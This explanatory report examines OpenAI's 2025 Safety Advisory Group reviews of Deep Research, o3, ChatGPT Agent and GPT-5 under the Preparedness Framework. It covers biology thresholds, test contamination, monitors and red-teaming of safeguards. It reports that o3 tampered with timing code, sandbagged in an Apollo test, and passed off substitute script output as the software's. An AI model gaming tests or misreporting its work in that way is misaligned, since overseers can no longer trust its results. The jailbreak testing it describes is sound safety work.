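# OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews of Deep Research, o3, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025

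## What the Safety Advisory Group decides and how a review works

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal OpenAI committee. Before OpenAI releases a new frontier model (one of the most advanced AI systems), SAG judges whether the model could help someone cause harm on a very large scale and whether its safeguards are strong enough. The group follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. In April 2025, SAG found that o3, a new reasoning model, did not reach the "High" level in biology. In July, it recommended that OpenAI treat a similar model, ChatGPT Agent, as High, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

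The two verdicts came less than four months apart, under the same version of the rules. The evidence was different and SAG weighed it differently, so it matters how much the rules leave to the group's judgment.

Other AI developers have similar policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these policies, meaning that a developer takes a particular step if a model reaches a capability level the developer fixed beforehand. Other developers also shared OpenAI's uncertainty. In 2025, several announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

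### Who decides

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, sets the membership rules. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, appoints SAG's members and chair, who are all company leaders from different parts of OpenAI. They serve for one year, and Leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The appendix gives neither the members' names nor their number, and its only requirement for who they should be is "a diversity of perspectives".

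SAG approves the threat models (accounts of how a given capability could lead to a catastrophe), decides whether the framework covers a release when that is unclear, and can ask for more testing. It makes recommendations but cannot stop a release. Leadership approves or rejects those recommendations, accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to launch. OpenAI says explicitly that Leadership can decide without SAG, and that SAG has no power to "filibuster".

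The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees Leadership. It can examine the process, require reports and review decisions. The board, which holds the only veto in the system, may reverse a decision or order a different course.

### Severe harm, High and Critical

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and it handles lesser harms through other policies. Under Version 2, OpenAI tests every covered release in the three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

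Each category has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs the safeguards during development too.

In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model. OpenAI sets that baseline as unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a new model's help counts in full even if last year's model gave nearly as much. Because biological threats are potentially more severe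 than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritizes the biology tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category.

The definition of High doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable or how to measure "meaningful". Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two careful people could therefore read the definition correctly, look at the same test results, and still disagree about whether a model is High.

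### A review, step by step

A review under version 2 starts with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and, if necessary, a "helpful-only" research version that almost never refuses. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model. Stein-Perlman objected that a safety decision needs an upper bound. OpenAI could estimate one by adding a margin to its results, but version 2 doesn't add one.

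Staff then compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for SAG. Version 2 lists three things the group can do next:

- find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards;
- find that it has not, and recommend no further action;
- ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

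A finding that a model has reached a threshold reflects both test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. The text links a finding of "not crossed" to scores that stayed under their indicative thresholds, but it has no rule for scores that go over, so SAG has to decide what they mean. Some of this discretion is justified, because an automated test measures a stand-in for the real danger. A model can do well on written questions about biology without being able to guide a novice through the practical work. But the discretion also makes it hard for an outsider to predict a verdict from the scores or to check one afterwards.

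The list also omits what SAG did with ChatGPT Agent, which was to recommend High treatment without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. The list is open-ended, so this broke no rule. The closest provision in version 2 is a promise to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document from May 2026, says that OpenAI had treated models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule out that they were. It explains that some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it.

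If safeguards are necessary, SAG receives a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. SAG also considers what comparable models from other companies already make possible. It can then say it is confident and recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. These options do not include an outright recommendation against release. OpenAI says SAG will try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

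Leadership then decides, and OpenAI publishes an account of the decision, in practice in a system card, the public document that accompanies a new model. For major releases, the company promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each Tracked Category, its reasons for releasing the model and anything else that was decisive. For a model beyond High, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize all of this to protect safety or intellectual property. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, commits the company to continue publishing its findings with each frontier model. OpenAI did not promise to publish the two internal reports or SAG's reasoning. It records that reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. The public has only the company's account of SAG's conclusions, and would not normally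 learn of a disagreement within the group or a recommendation that Leadership rejected.

### The two versions in force in 2025

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gave Deep Research a Medium rating in February 2025 under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It reviewed o3, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 under version 2 of the framework.

| | Beta (18 December 2023) | Version 2 (15 April 2025) |
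|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| High in biology | Help that lets anyone with basic training create a threat, or lets an expert develop a new one | Help that lets novices create known threats |
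| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Third-party testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted |

The change in the condition for release matters most for the 2025 verdicts. Under the beta, OpenAI scored a model with and without safeguards, and could release it only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower. It got that score by running the same tests again on the protected model. In version 2 OpenAI called this approach "flawed". Stein-Perlman agreed, because safeguards usually hold when a tester simply asks the question, which is little evidence that they would hold against a user trying to get around them. Under version 2, a High model stays High even with safeguards, and OpenAI can release it once Leadership, advised by SAG, is satisfied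 with those safeguards.

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, and neither had ever held back a release. But the two levels did distinguish between models below High. In the beta, Medium meant that a model gave meaningful help to existing experts who wanted to create a known threat, while High concerned people with only basic training. Since April 2025, a model just under High has received the same formal verdict as one far below it, and readers have to use the system card's wording and scores to tell them apart.

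OpenAI removed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that usage rules and investigations of misuse were better tools for handling it. Stein-Perlman agreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He conceded that many of the remedies may lie with society at large, but argued that OpenAI still had to do its part.

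Some checks on the company also became weaker. In the beta, OpenAI (2023) had promised audits by independent third parties, safety drills at least once a year, a monthly report to SAG, Leadership and the board, and consultation with the board over appointments to SAG. Version 2 gives the drills a lower priority, makes outside testing depend on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, and drops the monthly report and the consultation. Stein-Perlman called the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest", because he thought OpenAI had ignored the old promise.

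### How far the framework binds OpenAI

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They graded how strongly each clause of version 2 pushes OpenAI to act, on a scale from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". They found requests to evaluate a small minority of AI risks, and no demands. One reason they give is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could demand anything by that standard, so this part of the finding is hardly specific to OpenAI's text. Their point about power is harder to answer because it rests directly on Appendix B, under which the chief executive appoints SAG, can reject its advice and can act without it.

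Stein-Perlman found version 2 clearer than the beta about how tests and safeguards fit together, but still thought that it "isn't much of a commitment", mainly because of the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but never states how sure it must be that the safeguards work. He also doubted that SAG or the board would object to something Leadership wanted, or would prevail if they did. The policy's wording cannot confirm or refute that prediction.

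In partial defence, OpenAI acknowledges that the framework needs "internal and external accountability" and points to the board's power to reverse decisions, a channel for employees to report violations, and its public disclosures. It presents its safeguards as illustrations because many of the techniques need more research. It also sets conditions on its most controversial exception, which lets it relax safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor. The written conditions do constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

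Much of this looseness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. A California statute that came after the 2025 reviews allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's designated framework under that law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers readers to Appendix B for more detail on who decides about releases.

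Version 2 of the framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. About two weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "will evolve" the framework, but OpenAI had not published a third version by early December 2026.

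## Deep Research, o3 and o4-mini: two reviews that stopped short of High

In early 2025, SAG reviewed Deep Research, o3 and o4-mini, and placed them all below High. Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI released in April together with a smaller model, o4-mini. In both reviews, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

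### A launch without a system card

OpenAI released Deep Research on 2 February 2025 to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. A day later, in a note added to its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said it had tested the early o3 model and found it to be Medium risk. It said it would publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month.

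Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this order of events in *We're in Deep Research* (2025). By his account, OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests before even a limited release, but thought it had to share safety information only once a model reached Plus users, free users or outside developers. Mowshowitz argued that the release was not very limited with respect to the worst risks, because anyone could pay the $200. He also thought it went against the spirit of promises that AI companies had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. He expected the product to be safe, but complained that outsiders could not check. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom he quotes, could not tell from the launch post whether people had already tried to break the model's safeguards or OpenAI had only run automated tests.

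OpenAI kept its promise and published the card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, noted that Plus subscribers were getting access that day. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company finished its Preparedness tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then did further human and automated testing before widening access. This answers Brundage only in part, because OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so some of the evidence in the card may be newer than the decision to launch.

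### Medium in every category

The "indicators" in the beta framework worked much like the indicative thresholds of version 2. When a score met or came close to an indicator, SAG looked at the data more carefully before deciding on a level. OpenAI tested both the version it launched and a research version without the added safety training.

SAG rated Deep Research Medium overall and in all four categories, the highest rating that still allowed a release. Deep Research was the first OpenAI model rated Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3-mini Low in that category in a system card published two days before Deep Research went on sale.

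On persuasion, readers judged Deep Research's arguments more convincing than a randomly chosen human's about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI argued that a slow, expensive product with tight usage limits would be a poor tool for mass manipulation. On model autonomy, Deep Research fixed 68% of a standard set of software problems but won a medal in only 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI concluded that the model lacked the open-ended research ability that a High rating required.

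### How browsing inflates a score

The cybersecurity tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges at three levels of difficulty. For the official score, the model got twelve attempts at each challenge.

Because these challenges were public, many had solutions online. Developers usually protect a test by keeping its questions and answers out of the training data, but a browsing model can still look up the answers during the test, which OpenAI calls browsing-based contamination. A high score then shows that the model can find a published solution, which would not help it against a real target with no published solution.

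OpenAI reviewed the launched model's attempts and removed those in which the model had found hints or answers. This left some challenges with fewer than twelve valid attempts, so the company compared success rates for a single attempt instead.

| Level | Twelve attempts, no browsing | Twelve attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
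| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Without the contaminated attempts, the model with browsing did no better than the one without it, within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that web access had mostly helped the model find old solutions and had probably not made it better at hacking.

This correction did not affect the rating, because Deep Research passed the Medium indicator without browsing and stayed under the High indicator even when OpenAI counted the contaminated attempts. The company did not disclose either indicator's value, so a reader cannot tell how close 70% on professional challenges was to High. OpenAI also pointed out that these challenges are much easier than real attacks. The player knows that a weakness exists, has a hint about where to start, and does not have to avoid detection.

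### Biology scores and human baselines

OpenAI rated Deep Research Medium in biology because it found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It did not report a trial with people who had only basic training, the group that the High threshold concerns. It relied mainly on written tests and compared the model's scores with those of human specialists.

Three of these tests matter for the rest of the 2025 reviews:

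- **Protocol questions.** OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about common laboratory procedures and made them open-ended. Each describes a procedure containing a serious error and the result it produced, and the model has to explain how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience set the human baseline.
- **Tacit knowledge.** These multiple-choice questions cover things that specialists learn from colleagues or from doing the work themselves. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published them.
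- **Virology troubleshooting.** SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong.

| Test | Human baseline | Deep Research (February) | o3 and o4-mini (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol questions | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | 27–28% | Below 42%, except one o3 variant at 43% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | 68–72% | Above 63%, but no higher than 80% |
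| Virology troubleshooting | Average human 40% | 55–62% | Above 40% |

Compared with people, Deep Research did best on the multiple-choice tests. It beat a strong individual expert on tacit knowledge, though not the experts' consensus, and scored well above the human average of 40% in virology. The virology result is weaker evidence for High than it first appears, because GPT-4o, a much weaker model, had also beaten that average and would have qualified too if 40% were enough.

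Deep Research scored far below the median scientist on the protocol questions. OpenAI considers their open-ended format more realistic than multiple choice, and someone in a laboratory does not get a list of possible answers. This result is probably the best published evidence for stopping at Medium, although OpenAI did not explain how SAG weighed the tests against each other. Oddly, the launched version did better than the research version. Safety training should not teach a model to fix laboratory procedures, so OpenAI may not have drawn out the full abilities of the research version, which was meant to reveal them.

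Contamination seemed to matter less in biology. The tacit-knowledge and virology questions were not online, so browsing could help only by finding useful background. The protocol questions came from a published set, but web access changed the launched model's score by only one percentage point. OpenAI judged that contamination had little effect.

The company also asked biosecurity experts to use the model. Specialists from the firm Signature Science examined 31 scenarios involving new kinds of biological threat and rated none of the results High or Critical. They found Deep Research better than the earlier o1 at connecting ideas from different sources, but it did not produce answers that were both novel and technically feasible. Another group of experts judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat.

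That was the card's only direct judgment about novices, and it is weak support for a verdict below High. The experts had made limited use of the model, and they judged whether it could fully enable the average novice, which is a higher bar than the framework's standard of meaningful help to novices.

OpenAI nevertheless warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of High, and it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". It said it was strengthening its safeguards and building harder tests, and it urged others to prepare too, for example by tightening the physical security of dangerous materials. It did not name the tests or say what scores would have led to a High rating.

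### The April verdict on o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day after it published version 2 of the framework. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that SAG determined that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. The card has no persuasion rating because version 2 had dropped that category (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025).

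OpenAI had also dropped the Medium level, but it described the new models' biology skills in much the same terms as Deep Research's, saying they could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. It considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. It then repeated the February warning almost word for word, including the phrase "on the cusp". A reader could not tell from this whether o3 was any closer to High than Deep Research had been two months earlier.

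The protocol questions were the only test on which a model reached a level that Deep Research had not. All versions of o3 and o4-mini scored below the expert consensus, and all but one scored below the median expert. The exception, a helpful-only version of o3 with web access, scored 43% against the median of 42%. That difference is about one question out of 108, so the result was effectively a tie. It still mattered for the review because this version came closest to the worst case that OpenAI is supposed to measure under its framework.

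In July, OpenAI reported in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that further work to remove contamination had lowered o3's score, and that every model now scored below the median expert. The correction made SAG's April verdict easier to defend, but it came three months later. It also showed that contamination could affect a biology test on which OpenAI had seen little sign of it in February.

According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI never explained why it thought the model gave novices no meaningful help. The 94% figure comes from written questions, so it does not prove that o3 belonged above the threshold. But the objection about the missing explanation is sound, because OpenAI listed scores and a conclusion with almost no argument connecting them.

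The biology evidence in the o3 card was also narrower than in February. OpenAI described four written tests but no sessions with biosecurity experts like those for Deep Research. It had given the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access to test biological capabilities, but the card did not include their findings.

The reasons for a rating below High were clearer in the other two categories. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges within twelve attempts, but neither model could complete either of two simulated network attacks unless testers gave it part of the solution code. On AI self-improvement, both models did well at short, clearly specified coding tasks but poorly at open-ended research. When asked to replicate recent AI papers, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini 24%.

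### A monitor that the framework did not require

Because neither model reached High, OpenAI did not have to prepare a Safeguards Report. It still deployed a reasoning monitor, an AI system that checks for biological and chemical risk and can block the main model's answers. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours deliberately trying to get unsafe answers and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. To test the monitor, OpenAI simulated its response to each of these conversations and found that it would have caught 305, a recall of 98.7%.

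This is a good result on difficult material, but the simulation replayed finished conversations, whereas a real user can change approach after a block. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not simulated attackers who adapt this way and said it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them. The figure also covers only conversations that red-teamers had recognized as unsafe, and it does not measure how many harmless questions the monitor would block.

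The decision to deploy the monitor is consistent with the warning that High was near. It let OpenAI test a safeguard on real users before its own rules required one for release. It also means that OpenAI treated o3 more cautiously than the formal verdict suggests.

### The dispute over testing time

Five days before the o3 release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) linked the change to fears of an AI arms race. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless",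 quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. The o3 card contains a more specific defence. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate versions of the models, then repeated them on the versions it planned to release. A short final round is less worrying if most of the testing was already done. But OpenAI did not give dates or durations for its own biology tests, so readers cannot tell from the card how much time staff had, or how long SAG had to consider the results.

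The card does give a duration for one outside test, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, spent 15 days on early versions of o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* puts it at three weeks, which would match if the 15 were working days. Both figures are longer than the "less than a week" in the press reports, but METR was testing how well the models work on their own, so its schedule does not show how long anyone spent on biology.

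METR's findings also raised a problem that more testing time alone might not solve. In about 1% of attempts, o3 cheated on the task, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work. OpenAI wrote that this made "sandbagging", in which a model hides its full abilities during a test, a more realistic concern. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not have been visible there. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did find sandbagging by o3 in one of its own evaluations, even when the instructions gave the model no goal to protect. Neither group showed that o3 had held back on the biology questions. If it had, SAG would have seen scores that were too low, which would most naturally have led to the verdict it gave.

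The Decoder quotes METR as concluding that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI included a similar point in its summary of METR's work, which says that tests on a finished model let outsiders give only limited assurances and that testing during development could strengthen those assurances.

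## ChatGPT Agent: the first model treated as High in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and announced that it would be the first model the company treated as High in biology and chemistry. Agent belongs to the same family as o3. It combines Deep Research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI tool that used websites on a person's behalf, and it can run code on its own virtual computer.

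OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blog post of 18 June, predicted that the company's coming models would reach High. OpenAI wrote that it was unacceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It still placed o3 below the threshold, but it had already given o3 early versions of the planned safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. Anthropic had already taken a similar step in May, when it activated extra precautions for the release of Claude 4.

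### The cumulative argument

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains the reasoning for the decision in a single paragraph. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI has no definitive evidence that Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.
2. Its earlier models were already on the cusp of High.
3. Agent is a small improvement on them, and each recent improvement may look minor by itself.
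4. Together, steps like these "can move the model across the High capability threshold".

OpenAI therefore chose to apply the safeguards for a High model without finding that Agent was one.

This deals with a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it. If a company makes its models slightly more capable with every release, and its tests are too imprecise to detect a single step, no release will look much more dangerous than the last, and the company could pass the threshold without noticing. Even a modest chance that Agent had crossed the threshold was also reason enough to add safeguards, because leaving them out of a model above High could lead to many deaths, while adding them unnecessarily would cost OpenAI some money and block some harmless answers.

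But the argument does not show where the threshold is, because OpenAI did not say how large each step was or how many steps separated "on the cusp" from High. The same reasoning would have supported a High rating for o3 in April, since OpenAI had used the phrase "on the cusp" in February and o3 had improved on the protocol questions since then. The word "definitive" is also vague. OpenAI could have written the same paragraph whether SAG thought it 10% or 60% likely that Agent had crossed the threshold.

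By July, OpenAI also had most of the necessary safeguards ready, which made it easier to treat the model as High as a precaution than it would have been in the spring. OpenAI does not give this as a reason, so whether it influenced SAG is a guess.

### How much better was Agent at biology?

ChatGPT Agent performed close to o3 on OpenAI's own tests. Its clearest gain was on an outside evaluator's small set of questions.

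| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average human (40%) | No higher |
| Protocol questions | Below the median expert (42%) | Highest score so far |
| Tacit knowledge | Above 63%, below 80% | In the same range |
| Hard virology questions, chosen by SecureBio | Failed all 15 | Same as o3 |
| Hard literature questions, chosen by SecureBio | 4 of 10 | o3 averaged 1.5 of 10 |

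The literature questions require information that appears in only one publication or must be combined from several. SecureBio, the nonprofit that also supplied OpenAI's virology test, picked ten that o3 usually got wrong. They are useful for testing whether Agent can do something o3 cannot, but a poor measure of how much better it is at biology in general. With so few questions, a model with o3's 15% success rate would get four or more right by luck about one time in twenty.

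In other SecureBio tests, Agent scored below o3 on two sets of questions about practical laboratory work. These scores are weak evidence of what Agent could do, because the product had apparently changed during this testing and begun to answer after a few seconds of thought instead of a long search. On three longer tasks that involved tools, Agent did almost perfectly on one and partly succeeded on another. On the third, it could not get a piece of software to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

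Eight SecureBio staff members used a helpful-only version of Agent. They judged it to be about as capable as o3, but better at tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions. Their description is stronger than OpenAI's "incremental improvement", and they had tested both models.

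OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a specialist on questions of knowledge but did worse at carrying out tasks with tools, partly because of technical faults. The experts thought it could help people substantially, above all graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skill and good judgment, because the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

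How strongly the experts' opinions support a High rating depends on who counts as a novice. They came close to describing a model that had crossed the threshold if the framework counts graduate students with some laboratory experience as novices, but the model they described probably had not crossed it if the term means undergraduates who have only taken biology courses. OpenAI does not discuss which definition SAG used.

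In June, OpenAI had said it was investing in laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Such a study would provide direct evidence about whether a model meets the High threshold, but OpenAI reported none for Agent. In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, Agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below High.

### Why SAG accepted the safeguards

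Because OpenAI treated Agent as High, SAG also had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. After reading the internal Safeguards Report, the group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI published a summary of the report in the system card.

The safeguards address two dangers. One is the danger that defines High, novices who use the model to create a known threat. The other is experts who use it for the same purpose, which OpenAI added on the advice of outside specialists although the High definition does not mention it. OpenAI expected that anyone trying to cause severe harm would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. That gives the company time to notice, so it combined measures that block answers with measures that find and remove the user:

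- **Safety training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on research that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.
- **A two-stage monitor.** A fast classifier checks all Agent traffic for biology. A reasoning model then examines what the classifier picks out and decides whether the user may see it.
- **Account bans.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for people who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, tell the police.
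- **Rapid repair.** A team fixes weaknesses that come to light after release. In OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), the company offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards on all of its test questions.

The classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a much harder test, which included examples that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI accepted many false alarms in return, and about a third of what the monitor flagged in that test was harmless. With safety training alone, ChatGPT Agent gave safe answers to 87.9% of difficult prompts from specialists with relevant PhDs, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini.

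These figures look poor against the standard Heidecke had given Axios a month earlier, when he said 99% would not be sufficient and OpenAI needed something "like, near perfection". The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI filled the tests with hard cases and an attacker has to get past several layers of safeguards. But the layers may fail on the same prompts, so multiplying their error rates could understate how much gets through. OpenAI gave no figure for the whole system.

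The best evidence on the whole system comes from people who tried to break it. Sixteen experienced testers with biosafety-related PhDs made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says it fixed the cause of each one before release or decided, after review, that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses. It considered Agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but warned that the system depended heavily on one kind of monitoring.

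The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card it had not yet sent UK AISI the updated system for retesting. OpenAI's September post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), reports that UK AISI had by then submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, in work that also covered GPT-5. According to the post, UK AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end an attacker would probably have set off enough alarms to get banned. UK AISI had access to internal information that a real attacker would lack. Its own post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the collaboration and the access but contains no findings, so OpenAI is the only public source for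 the favourable judgment.

Finding and fixing seven attacks clearly made the product safer. It is harder to know what the number implies about attacks that nobody has found. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It accepted this risk because finding one would be difficult, users who tried might lose their accounts, and it expected to learn of public discoveries quickly. It accepted four other risks as well:

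- experts disagree about some research, so its rules might allow content that is too dangerous;
- users might gradually collect information that is harmful only in combination;
- a user might briefly see harmful material while Agent was working, even if the monitor blocked the final answer;
- vetted customers, whom OpenAI planned to give a less restricted version, might misuse it or fail to protect it.

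OpenAI gives a short reason for accepting each of these risks, such as its cautious rules or its vetting of customers, but does not estimate how likely any of them is. SAG's finding is therefore a judgment that the remaining risk was small enough, and outsiders do not know how small the group thought it was or what would have changed its mind.

### What the novice study measured

OpenAI also tested whether Agent helped people without training in biology. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in other scientific and technical fields and gave them at least a day to get used to the product. Each person then took two one-hour quizzes, each on a different biological threat, with 10 to 15 questions that required long written answers. For one quiz, they could use search engines and other resources but no language model. For the other, they had Agent, so the scores with and without Agent on any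 one quiz come from different people.

| | Without Agent | With Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First quiz | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second quiz | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The average score was 5.8 points higher with Agent on the first quiz and 0.9 points lower on the second. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. This is a difference between averages of 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 points on the first quiz.

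OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, about 95% of such studies would have shown a larger gain than OpenAI saw on the first quiz, and about 99% would have on the second. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than simply failing to find one.

The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the first quiz, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on the second. This study was too small to rule out a gain of 5 or 10 points, which could matter if it let a few people do something they could not do before.

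The participants also used a version of Agent with its safeguards on. If Agent refused to answer the dangerous questions, their scores would hardly change, however much the underlying model knew. The High threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards, so the study could not have shown whether Agent had crossed it. The same quizzes with a helpful-only version would have provided better evidence, although a written quiz cannot measure laboratory skill.

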